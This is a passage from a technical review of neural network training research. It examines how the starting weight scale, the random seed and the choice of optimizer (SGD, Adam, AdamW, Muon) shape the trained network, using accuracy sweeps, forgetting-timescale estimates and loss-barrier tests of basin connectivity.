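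*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to reproduce their input, using only a single image of the digit 7. Two simple functions fit this example, one that copies any input and one that always draws the same 7. Convolutional networks with up to five layers learned to copy fairly accurately, while 20-layer ones drew the 7 whatever the input was.

Zhang and colleagues also tried six initialization schemes and five optimizers. All the optimizers fitted the training image, but their outputs on new images differed drastically. To separate the update rule from the learning rate, they ran SGD both at its usual rate and at the lower rates that the adaptive methods needed. Initialization mattered too. The Kaiming scheme produced heavy artifacts on new images. Its weights have about 1.4 times the standard deviation of Xavier weights in a layer with equally many inputs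 and outputs. Repeating the main experiment with other seeds changed little. Because they varied one factor at a time and judged most of these differences by eye, the study does not show whether an optimizer's effect depends on the initialization.

### Initialization memory in 6,250 image classifiers

Das and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They trained ResNet-9, a convolutional network with 6.58 million parameters and batch normalization, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the standard random starting weights by 25 different factors, from 0.1 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. They then trained the network with every combination of these factors, five optimizers (SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon), five batch sizes from 16 to 256, and ten seeds. Every run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a learning rate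 that started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve.

Their measure of initialization memory compares the average accuracy over the ten seeds at each scale:

memory = highest average accuracy − lowest average accuracy

A value of zero means that the initialization scale does not affect the trained network's accuracy. For each run, they used the saved copy of the network with the lowest loss on held-out images.

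With a batch size of 128, SGD's test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a memory of 26.5 percentage points before rounding. All of these networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly, so the difference didn't show in training accuracy. The memory was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. AdamW and Muon used a little weight decay and Adam used none, so weight decay doesn't explain their advantage over SGD.

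The accuracies on held-out images after the full 300 epochs show how the two factors interact:

| Optimizer (batch size 128) | Smallest start (0.1) | Largest start (2.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 85.6% | 61.2% | 24.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 88.6% | 67.1% | 21.5 |
| Adam | 88.5% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| AdamW | 88.6% | 86.0% | 2.6 |
| Muon | 88.6% | 85.9% | 2.7 |

Switching from SGD to Adam raised accuracy by 2.9 points at the smallest initialization scale and by 25.1 points at the largest. Scale had little effect under Adam and a large effect under SGD, so varying it under only one optimizer would give a misleading picture of how much it matters. SGD was sensitive even over a narrower range, with test accuracy falling from 72.7% to 62.0% between scales of 0.5 and 1.8.

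Smaller batches reduced SGD's memory slightly, to 22.8 points at a batch size of 16, and adding momentum reduced it further, to 10.9 points. Adam's memory was 1.6 points at the same batch size. However, Adam reached its lowest held-out loss after about six epochs, before it had fitted the training data, so the comparison is not between zero-loss solutions. The difference between the optimizers remained at the end of training, when accuracy at the two extreme scales differed by 0.7 points for Adam and 19.1 points for SGD.

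The size of the weights followed the same pattern as the accuracy. Under SGD, larger starting weights led to larger final weights. Under Adam, AdamW and Muon, the final weights were similar in size at all starting scales, much like the characteristic sizes that Im and colleagues saw.

### Retuning SGD

Das and colleagues chose a learning rate that is low for SGD so that the memory would be easy to see. They then tested whether SGD could lose the memory under other settings.

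Training for longer barely reduced the memory. At a batch size of 16, it was 22.8 points after 300 epochs and 21.9 after 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. At a batch size of 128, it stayed at about 26 points. The 5,000-epoch runs used one seed and five scales.

Raising the learning rate and adding L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weights that acts as weight decay under plain SGD, had much larger effects. This table gives SGD's memory in percentage points at a batch size of 128:

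| Initial learning rate | No L2 | L2 strength 0.001 | L2 strength 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| 0.01 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Each change helps on its own, but only combining them removes nearly all of the memory. Most of these entries come from a single seed, although the differences are much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, which was under one point for SGD at the original settings.

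Das and colleagues also tried the standard recipe for networks of this kind: a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, and data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images). With a batch size of 128, SGD reached 94.2% test accuracy, the highest in the study, from both the smallest and the largest initialization scale. Adam with the same augmentation reached 88.5% and 89.0%, though without weight decay or comparable tuning. SGD had by far the largest initialization memory in the main experiment but none under this recipe, so initialization memory depends on the whole recipe, not on the optimizer alone.

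They ran this last comparison only at the two extreme scales. With batches of 16, the loss nearly diverged in the first epoch for some seeds, and those runs never fully recovered.

The reason for a large memory can also change with depth. Under low-rate SGD at a batch size of 128, networks with 56 and 110 layers had memories of 24.2 and 20.4 points, similar to ResNet-9's. But from the largest initialization, the 56-layer network reached only about 61% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was poor because it failed to train, whereas ResNet-9 fitted the data but reached a worse solution.

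Das and colleagues argue that the mechanisms that erase a network's memory of its initialization also improve its accuracy on new data. That holds for their classifiers but not in general. In Singh's table-recovery task, Adam was insensitive to the initialization scale but reached a poor solution every time.

### Three forgetting clocks

To explain these results, Das and colleagues estimate how much three mechanisms have changed the network by the end of training, and call these estimates forgetting timescales, or clocks. The idea comes from the two-weight model that predicts pqx, in which small-batch noise slowly shrinks the imbalance p² − q².

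With infinitely small steps, gradient descent never changes the imbalance. If the run ends with the product pq equal to t, the imbalance D determines the size of the final weights:

p² + q² = √(D² + 4t²)

Suppose fitting the data requires pq = 1. If the weights (p, q) start at (1, 6), the imbalance p² − q² is 1 − 36 = −35, and they end near (0.17, 5.92), with a squared length of about 35. The final weights are large because of the initialization, since (1, 1) also fits the data and has a squared length of only 2.

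Three mechanisms can remove this imbalance:

- **Noise from small batches.** In each step, the noise changes the imbalance by an amount proportional to η²/b, where η is the learning rate and b the batch size.
- **Weight decay.** Each step multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)², where λ is the strength of the decay.
- **Adaptive steps.** Adam rescales the gradients of p and q differently, which changes the imbalance by an amount proportional to η. For example, a sign-descent step from (1, 6) towards a smaller product leads to (1 − η, 6 − η), and the imbalance goes from −35 to −35 + 10η.

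Adding up these effects over all the steps of a run gives the three clocks:

SGD clock = (1/b) × sum of η²

weight-decay clock = λ × sum of η

adaptive clock = sum of η

Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the SGD clock but leaves the other two clocks unchanged. This is why SGD with a low learning rate is so slow to lose its dependence on initialization.

The main experiment used 40,000 training images and a batch size of 128, so 300 epochs take 93,750 steps. Ignoring the cosine decay, the SGD clock reaches 93,750 × 0.001² / 128 ≈ 0.0007, and the adaptive clock reaches 93,750 × 0.001 ≈ 94. Extending SGD's run to 5,000 epochs raises its clock only to about 0.012. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight-decay strength of 0.001, the weight-decay clock reaches 0.94, and SGD's memory was 17.4 points. At a strength of 0.005, the clock reaches 4.7, and SGD's memory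 was 0.9 points.

The same formula gives the SGD clock for all of the runs without L2 regularization:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
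| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

The memory falls almost steadily as the clock rises, even though the runs differ in batch size, learning rate and length. Only the third and fourth rows are out of order, by one point. The last row is less informative because its networks reached only about 91% training accuracy.

The weight-decay clock also predicts some of the results well. At a batch size of 128, the clock is 0.94 for both a learning rate of 0.001 with a weight-decay strength of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01 with a strength of 0.001. The memories were similar, at 18.5 and 17.4 points respectively. At a batch size of 16, the clock is 7.5 for both combinations, but the memories were 2.8 and 0.4 points. The run with the higher learning rate also had a much higher SGD clock, so the two mechanisms may have worked together.

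Das and colleagues also tested the clocks by measuring, at every epoch, how steeply held-out accuracy changed with the initialization scale, and plotting this sensitivity against the clock instead of the epoch. The curves for the five batch sizes then roughly overlapped. This is weak evidence for SGD, because its sensitivity hardly changed during training and flat curves overlap on almost any horizontal scale. Adam's sensitivity fell by a factor of 10 to 100, so its overlap is a better test. They describe the match as approximate and the clocks as a way to organize the results, since the derivations cover only linear networks.

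The two-weight model shows how a network's final weights can depend on its initialization. It doesn't explain why accuracy would also depend on initialization, because the weights (0.17, 5.92) and (1, 1) compute the same function.

Batch normalization partly explains this. If a layer's outputs are normalized, multiplying its weights by c leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the gradient by c, so an SGD step becomes c² times smaller relative to the weights. The largest starting scale was 25 times the smallest, so SGD's first relative steps were about 625 times smaller from the largest start. Adam's step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so its relative steps were only about 25 times smaller. The initialization scale therefore partly sets the effective learning rate. This would explain why SGD improved with a higher learning rate and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights.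 It also fits the result after 5,000 epochs, since longer training does not make the relative steps larger.

### Other sweeps of the starting scale

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) compares optimizers on a simple memory task from three initializations: all zeros, small random weights, and random weights 1,000 times larger. Muon behaved much the same from the small weights as from zero. From the large weights, its updates kept the same balanced structure but were noisier. The comparison is more about the path of training than the final solution, but it is consistent with the other experiments, in which the initial scale had little effect on Muon.

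The effect of initialization scale can also depend on when training stops. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained classifiers from very small starting weights. Accuracy rose quickly while the loss hardly changed, then dropped sharply and recovered only much later. On images of handwritten digits, the drop occurred with SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam, and was smallest with Adam at the settings they used. They did not compare optimizers systematically, but their result shows that a table crossing optimizers with initialization scales can look different after 10 epochs than after 300, because runs from different scales may be at different stages of the same process.

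In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) varied optimizer, initialization scale and depth together in networks designed to limit how much their outputs can change with their inputs. On theoretical grounds, they favoured a starting scale that keeps signals at nearly constant strength from layer to layer. On a physics dataset, however, a standard scheme with weights about a tenth as large worked better, so an initialization that looks good before training does not necessarily lead to the best trained network.

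### Varying the random seed

Das and colleagues compared different sizes of starting weights, not different random directions. They averaged over the seeds before comparing sizes, so their measure of memory deliberately leaves out the effect of the seed. Each seed also set the order of the training images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the random weights from that of the data order. The seed had little effect on accuracy, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.3 to 0.7 points for SGD at a batch size of 128.

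A small crossed experiment on language models found a similar pattern. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports results for a model with 125 million parameters, trained with four optimizers and three seeds. NorMuon is a variant of Muon, and the schedule-free versions do not need a learning-rate schedule. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better:

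| Optimizer | Seed 1337 | Seed 1338 | Seed 1339 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | 3.292 | 3.305 | 3.304 | 3.300 |
| Schedule-free NorMuon | 3.318 | 3.320 | 3.316 | 3.318 |
| AdamW | 3.354 | 3.348 | 3.348 | 3.350 |
| Schedule-free AdamW | 3.399 | 3.398 | 3.403 | 3.400 |

The four optimizers rank in the same order for all three seeds. Their averages differ by up to 0.100, about fifty times the 0.002 difference among the seeds' averages, so the choice of optimizer affected this outcome far more than the seed did. But some of the gap may exist because some optimizers train faster. The experiment does not show that the optimizers would reach different solutions if training continued until the loss stopped falling.

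*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures a geometric property of how a network treats pairs of images from the same class, rather than loss, in two small networks trained on handwritten digits. In one network, the share of pairs with this property ranged from 13% to almost 100% before training, but only from 88.8% to 89.0% across five seeds after training. Across SGD, Adam and RMSProp, it ranged from 89.0% to 93.0%. The standard deviation across optimizers was about 23 times that across seeds in this network, and about 11 times in the other. The experiments varied the seed and the optimizer separately, so they cannot show whether the two interact. All three optimizers also used the same learning rate, so the gap between them could partly be a tuning effect, like the one that Das and colleagues found.

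*An Analysis of Optimizer Choice on Energy Efficiency and Performance* (2025) uses a larger crossed design, with three image datasets, eight tuned optimizers and fifteen seeds, or 360 runs in total. Fifteen seeds give a much better estimate of the noise floor than the three to ten in the other studies. Tuning each optimizer avoids the problem of a shared learning rate, but it means the optimizers differ in their settings as well as their update rules.

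The starting weights can leave a trace in a trained network even when the seed has little effect on loss or accuracy. Das and colleagues cite work by Tong and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can retain a fingerprint of the seed they were trained from. To detect this trace, an experiment has to compare the networks' predictions on individual inputs, for pairs of seeds as well as pairs of optimizers.

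*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compares the predictions of about 150,000 models with many architectures, optimizers, settings and initializations. If each model's predictions are treated as a point in a very high-dimensional space, the points all lie close to the same low-dimensional surface. Changing the starting weights or the optimizer therefore seems to vary the predictions in fewer ways than the number of weights would suggest. But two networks can lie on the same surface and still be far enough apart to label many images differently, so this finding is compatible with the disagreement that Im and colleagues measured.

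## Tests of whether runs from one starting point end in the same basin

Basin tests check whether two networks trained from the same starting weights end in the same linearly connected basin, where the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Comparisons of accuracy or predictions measure how differently the networks behave, not where their weights lie on the loss surface. Two runs of the same optimizer often end in different basins, so finding an SGD run and an Adam run from one start in different basins does not by itself show that the optimizer determined the basin.

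### Measuring a loss barrier

To run the test, researchers copy a network, train the two copies differently, mix their final weights in varying proportions and record the loss of each mixture. If A and B are the final weights, a mixture with a share t of B has the weights (1 − t)A + tB. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss above what one would expect from mixing the losses of the two ends. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use this form, where L is the training loss:

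barrier = largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of L((1 − t)A + tB) − (1 − t)L(A) − tL(B)

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are in one linearly connected basin. Researchers test a few mixtures of the two networks' weights and set a threshold for the barrier. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) tested eleven evenly spaced mixtures, measured error rate instead of loss, and treated barriers below about two percentage points as low.

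A network with two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x)

Suppose the training inputs are (0.8, 0.2), (−0.8, 1.8) and the negatives of both, the target is always 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. With both output weights equal to 1, two quite different settings fit all four points:

- In the diagonal solution, w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (−1, −1).
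- In the horizontal solution, w₁ = (1.25, 0) and w₂ = (−1.25, 0).

Halfway between the two solutions, w₁ is (1.125, 0.5) and w₂ is its negative. Both neurons output zero on the input (−0.8, 1.8) and on its negative, so the network predicts 0 for two of the four points, and the loss is 1. The barrier between the solutions is therefore 1.

### Matching the neurons

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weights but not the function. For example, swapping the two neurons of the diagonal solution changes w₁ to (−1, −1) and w₂ to (1, 1). Averaging the original and swapped weights puts both neurons at (0, 0), so the network predicts 0 for all four points and its loss is 2. The barrier between these two equivalent solutions is twice as high as the barrier between the diagonal and horizontal solutions.

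Researchers therefore match the neurons before mixing, reordering those of one network so that each lines up with the most similar neuron in the other. They judge similarity by the weights or by the neurons' outputs. Matching reduces the barrier between the diagonal solution and its swapped copy to zero, but it can't remove the barrier between the diagonal and horizontal solutions, which is 1 whichever way the neurons are ordered.

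According to Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that SGD solutions from different random starts are all linearly connected once their hidden units are reordered. The paper also reports that Ainsworth and colleagues later matched separately trained networks in this way and found loss barriers of about zero, but only in networks 16 to 32 times wider than standard. In Kiss and colleagues' own experiments on the image network ResNet-20, the barriers stayed large after matching at both the standard width and twice that width.

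Matching algorithms may not find the best order of neurons, so the barrier that remains after matching is only an upper limit on the barrier under the best order. It may mean that the networks differ in more than the order of their neurons, or that the algorithm missed a better order. Transformers need more alignment, because their attention heads can also be reordered and their residual stream rotated. Singh's rotated twins, for example, had to be rotated back before their weights could sensibly be averaged.

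### How one weight can change the basin

Frankle and colleagues introduced the copy-and-mix test in 2020. They trained the two copies with different SGD noise, meaning a different order of training data and different random changes to the images. Altıntaş and colleagues report that small fully connected networks in the 2020 study stayed linearly connected even when the copies separated at the very start of training, while larger image networks did so only if the copies first shared an early part of training.

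Different SGD noise disturbs the copies at every step, which makes it hard to tell when the disturbance matters. Kwok and colleagues instead gave both copies the same data in the same order and slightly changed one copy's weights at a single chosen point in training, so any later difference must come from that change. They tried random changes in all directions, and changes along the gradient of an extra batch, which imitate one additional training step.

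In one experiment, ResNet-20 was trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps. Changing the initial weights along the extra gradient by 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier at the end of training, as did changing a single weight. In the linear models discussed earlier, a small shift in the starting point moves the endpoint by a similarly small distance, but here a tiny shift sent the run to another basin.

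The sensitivity faded quickly. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, caused much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only changes about 10% the size of the starting weights still caused any barrier.

Matching the neurons did not lower these barriers. The copies began with their neurons already aligned, and Kwok and colleagues argue that a better matching algorithm would probably not help either. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher, which suggests that the copies learned different functions. However, the networks' training loss was about 0.13 rather than zero, and their test accuracies were 88% to 90%.

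A warm-up phase ten times longer, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a small value, reduced the barriers, as did larger batches and a wider network with fewer layers. Weight decay and Adam raised them. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up gave the most stable runs, but barriers remained for changes at initialization.

### What a comparison of SGD and Adam needs

These results undermine the most obvious test of whether the optimizer determines the basin, which is to train one copy of the network with SGD and another with Adam and look for a barrier between them. From the first step, the two runs differ by far more than the 0.01% relative change that was enough to move an SGD run to another basin. In a convolutional layer where each neuron has 288 incoming weights, the standard starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Adam's first step at a learning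 rate of 0.001 changes each weight by about 0.001, or 1.2% of that standard deviation, which is over a hundred times larger. A barrier between the SGD and Adam runs would therefore be likely even if update geometry had no systematic effect on the basin.

A useful test needs a baseline for each optimizer. From the same starting weights, one would measure the error barrier between two SGD runs that differ by a tiny perturbation, between two such Adam runs, and between an SGD run and an Adam run. If the same-optimizer barriers are already large, the SGD-Adam barrier reveals little about the effect of the optimizer. Comparing the heights may not help, because combining the weights of networks from different basins can produce a network that is close to guessing, which leaves the error rate little room to rise further.

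An experiment can isolate the optimizer's effect by training one network until two copies trained onward with the same optimizer would reliably stay in one basin, and only then splitting it into copies. A loss barrier that appears only when the copies use different optimizers would then be due to the optimizer. The next section covers a similar approach, in which experiments change the optimizer partway through a run.

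Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were also orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but more pre-training did not always help. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on two text-inference tasks, the copies that started from the most heavily pre-trained version had the largest barriers. So the noise floor may not be low even when two optimizers start from the same pre-trained model.

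### Adam's noise floor is higher

Altıntaş and colleagues measured same-optimizer barriers for both SGD and Adam. Each pair started from identical weights and differed only in its SGD noise. They began with linear networks of one to eight layers, trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the barrier in test error, in percentage points, at a batch size of 1,024:

| Layers | SGD, rate 0.01 | SGD, rate 0.1 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.005 |
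|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | Unstable | 73.78 | 68.22 |

Every network had a test accuracy above 90% except in the unstable setting. With eight layers, averaging the weights of two SGD runs at the lower learning rate did no harm, but averaging those of two Adam runs produced a network that misclassified most images.

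Despite these barriers, both Adam runs classified the digits well, and they may have learned nearly the same linear function but divided it among the layers in different ways. In the two-weight model that predicts pqx, for example, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical predictions, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), always predict zero.

Adam's large early steps are one plausible reason for its higher noise floor. Suppose the two copies get different batches, so a weight's first gradient is 0.0001 in one and −0.0001 in the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves the copies 0.00002 apart. The size of Adam's first step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves them 0.002 apart, a hundred times as far.

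In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the difference between SGD and Adam depended at least partly on how they were tuned. The barrier in test error was 0.05 points for SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. For Adam, it was 0.06 points at a rate of 0.001 and 2.86 points at 0.005. Adding a warm-up at the higher rate reduced the barrier to 0.23 points.

Pairs of networks trained with SGD are not always connected either. Altıntaş and colleagues found higher barriers for networks that share weights across an image, as convolutional networks do, and on harder datasets. Their study and that of Kwok and colleagues both show that Adam amplifies small differences more than SGD does, but neither mixed an SGD-trained network with an Adam-trained one, so they don't show that the two optimizers lead to separate basins.

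### Changing only Adam's memory

Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization*, changed the starting value of Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, rather than the optimizer itself. This average normally starts at zero, but they started it at small random positive values. They kept the network's starting weights, the data and the random seeds the same.

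The change mainly affects the first steps. If v₀ is the starting value, Adam's first step is

−ηg/√(g² + β₂v₀/(1 − β₂))

With v₀ = 0, Adam's first step is a sign-descent step of size η. With v₀ = g² and the usual β₂ of 0.999, its size is η/√1,000, or about 3% of η.

The two copies were identical at the start of training, but by the end the test error rose along the straight line between them. Abuduweili and Liu conclude that the new starting value changes the loss landscape. But the loss is the same function of the weights in both runs, so it would be more accurate to say the runs reached different parts of the same landscape.

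The experiment has no baseline for how far runs separate by chance. Two ordinary Adam runs that differ in a single weight might have separated just as far, so the barrier alone doesn't show that v₀ has a systematic effect. The accuracy results are stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 networks trained with the usual Adam averaged 95.25% test accuracy over five seeds, and those trained with random starting values for v averaged 95.87%. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, so the gain is much larger than the variation between seeds. An optimizer's starting state can affect the result even when the network's starting weights stay the same.

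### Paths with a bend

A low-loss curve can connect two solutions even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. In the model that predicts pqx, suppose fitting the data requires pq = 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.56. The curve of all positive weights with pq = 1 connects them at zero loss, so they lie in one connected region of solutions but not in one linearly connected basin.

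In large networks, researchers look for such routes by adding a third set of weights, C, as a bend in the path:

- for t up to ½, the weights are (1 − 2t)A + 2tC
- for t above ½, the weights are (2 − 2t)C + (2t − 1)B

C starts halfway between A and B. At each step, the procedure picks a random point on the path, computes the loss there and moves C to lower that loss. A and B stay fixed.

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, used this method on VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They connected a network trained with SGD to one trained with Adam, and every point on the path was nearly as accurate as its ends. They could also connect the SGD network to networks trained with batches 40 times larger, much less weight decay, or starting weights with a larger spread.

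Finding the bend point C takes a training run of its own, and the search is flexible because C has as many weights as the network. If the search connects almost every pair of networks, we can't learn much from it about which pairs are different. Kwok and colleagues chose the straight-line test partly for this reason, citing work that suggests bent paths may connect most or all minima. Bent paths are more useful when researchers also measure how the networks change along them.

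### The solutions open to each optimizer

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, do this for AdamW and Muon. They also ask, as a theoretical question, whether the subset of zero-loss solutions at which a particular optimizer could settle is connected, and whether it overlaps with another optimizer's subset.

Weight decay makes it possible to define these sets. Take an optimizer with the update

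W ← W − η(U + λW)

where U never has a size above 1 by the optimizer's own measure. In Muon, for example, U has singular values of at most 1. The step can add at most η to the size of W, and the decay multiplies the existing size by 1 − ηλ:

new size ≤ (1 − ηλ) × old size + η

If the size is above 1/λ, the excess shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. Wherever the run starts, the weights it converges to can't be larger than 1/λ. For AdamW, a similar limit on the largest weight follows from Xie and Li's proof, provided that the run converges. Zhang and colleagues define an optimizer's solution set as all the loss-minimizing weight settings that respect its limit. In a two-layer network, each layer has to respect it separately:

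| Optimizer | Measure that must not exceed 1/λ |
|---|---|
| AdamW and Signum | Largest absolute entry |
| Gradient descent with momentum and normalized steps | Root of the summed squares |
| Muon | Largest singular value |

These sets can have no point in common even when they lie on one connected line of solutions. In the earlier linear model, the zero-loss solutions form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. With a weight decay of 3, AdamW's weights can't exceed 1/3, so the only point on the line where it can settle is (1/3, 1/3). With a weight decay of √5, about 2.24, normalized gradient descent can settle only at (0.2, 0.4).

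If AdamW's weight decay falls to 2.5, its set grows into the segment from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.4), which touches the other set. Zhang and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks behave the same way. If one optimizer's weight decay stays fixed while the other's rises, the two sets either overlap throughout or separate once and stay separate.

The optimizer and its weight decay determine which solutions are available, and the starting weights can affect which of them a run reaches. For an idealized version of optimizers such as Muon and Signum, Zhang and colleagues proved that every solution in the available set is a possible endpoint, because a run that starts there can stay there.

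### One connected set in wide networks

Zhang and colleagues also proved that each optimizer's set is connected when a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough. One can then move between any two solutions in the set without raising the loss or exceeding the optimizer's limit.

For Muon and normalized gradient descent, the required width is 4P, where P is the number of different sets of training inputs on which a neuron can be active. The first of the proof's two parts merges neurons that are active on the same inputs and have output weights of the same sign. This can be done gradually, without changing any prediction or increasing the size of either layer. At most 2P neurons remain in use, which is no more than half the network.

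Next, one reorders the neurons so that solution A uses one half of the network and solution B uses the other. One can then fade A out and B in by multiplying both layers of A's neurons by √(1 − t) and both layers of B's neurons by √t. A neuron's output is a product of weights from the two layers, so the square roots multiply, and the prediction on each training input is

(1 − t) × A's prediction + t × B's prediction

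Both predictions equal the target, so the mixture does too. Zhang and colleagues checked that neither layer exceeds the limit along the way.

For AdamW and Signum, a sufficient width provably exists and depends only on the data and the weight decay, but the theorems give no simple formula for it. The theorems require much wider networks than anyone trains, because P, the number of activation patterns, can grow as fast as the number of examples raised to the power of the input dimension. Even the example with four training points has nine activation patterns by this definition, so a width of 4P is 36 neurons.

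### AdamW and Muon on opposite sides of a barrier

In narrow networks, the zero-loss solutions can split into separate pieces, and two optimizers can converge to different pieces. The network with two neurons and four training points is the smallest case of a construction that Zhang and colleagues use to prove this. Each of its zero-loss solutions is either the diagonal or the horizontal solution, possibly with the neurons swapped or with one layer scaled up and the other scaled down.

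Every path between the diagonal and horizontal solutions raises the loss. On the input (−0.8, 1.8), the first neuron's weighted sum w₁·x is positive in the diagonal solution and negative in the horizontal one, so it must be zero somewhere along any path. At that point, the first neuron outputs 0 on both this input and its negative. The second neuron can be active on at most one of the two, so the network predicts 0 for at least one of them. The target is 1, so the loss is at least ½. If the neurons are swapped in one solution, the same argument applies to the input (0.8, 0.2). The loss barrier is 1 along the straight line between the solutions and ½ along the best bent path.

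The two solutions also differ in size. For each, one can rescale the layers to make the larger of the two as small as possible. This gives the following sizes:

| Solution | Largest entry | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Horizontal | 1.12 | 1.58 |

The diagonal solution is smaller by AdamW's measure and the horizontal one by Muon's. Each optimizer limits the size of its solution, by its own measure, to 1/λ, where λ is its weight decay. If AdamW's λ is between 0.89 and 1, only the diagonal solution is within its limit. If Muon's λ is between 0.60 and 0.63, only the horizontal solution is. When both conditions hold, a loss barrier of at least ½ separates any zero-loss solution that AdamW converges to from any that Muon converges to, whatever the starting weights.

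This is the clearest proof that update geometry can determine the basin, but it depends on unusual settings. In the GPT-2 experiments described below, the best weight decay was usually 0.1 or 0.01. Those values give limits of 10 and 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out either solution for either optimizer. The barrier also depends on the narrow width. With two spare neurons, the diagonal solution could be faded out while the horizontal one is faded in, and the loss would stay at zero.

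### AdamW and Muon in GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues then trained small language models with the GPT-2 architecture, with about 30 million parameters, on five text datasets. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and they tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer and dataset. They aligned the neurons, attention heads and residual streams of two separately trained networks before measuring the barrier between them. The table gives the average barriers over five seeds, in nats of loss on held-out text, between networks trained with the same optimizer:

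| Dataset | AdamW, straight | AdamW, bent | Muon, straight | Muon, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A barrier of 0.45 means that, on a typical prediction, the worst mixture gives the correct next token about 36% less probability than one would expect from the two ends. So even two networks trained with the same optimizer were not in one linearly connected basin, at least after this alignment. A path with one bend removed most of the barrier in every case.

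Another experiment, using a larger model trained on One Billion Word, connected a network trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon and measured the stable rank of the weight matrices along the path. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is only 1.03, because one direction dominates.

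| Position on the path | Stable rank | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AdamW) | 60.6 | 3.51 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 3.53 |
| 0.3 | 77.8 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 3.53 |
| 0.7 | 108.1 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 123.3 | 3.52 |
| 1 (Muon) | 139.9 | 3.48 |

Along the path from the AdamW-trained network to the Muon-trained one, the stable rank more than doubled, while the loss stayed within 0.07. This fits with Muon taking equal-sized steps in every direction. Matrices trained with Muon have more even singular values, while those trained with AdamW have a few that are much larger than the rest. Along the path between two networks trained with the same optimizer, the stable rank stayed roughly constant.

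The losses in the table imply a barrier of about 0.06 between the AdamW and Muon networks. This equals the bent-path barrier between two networks trained with the same optimizer on this dataset, though those networks were smaller. The AdamW and Muon solutions appear to lie in one connected low-loss region, but the optimizer that produced each one can be identified from its singular values.

The difference between the ends of the path is more informative than the gradual change along it, because each half of the path is a straight mixture of two sets of weights and should have intermediate singular values. Zhang and colleagues trained the bend with Adam and then with Muon, and the change in the singular values looked similar, so it doesn't depend on which of the two optimizers trained the bend.

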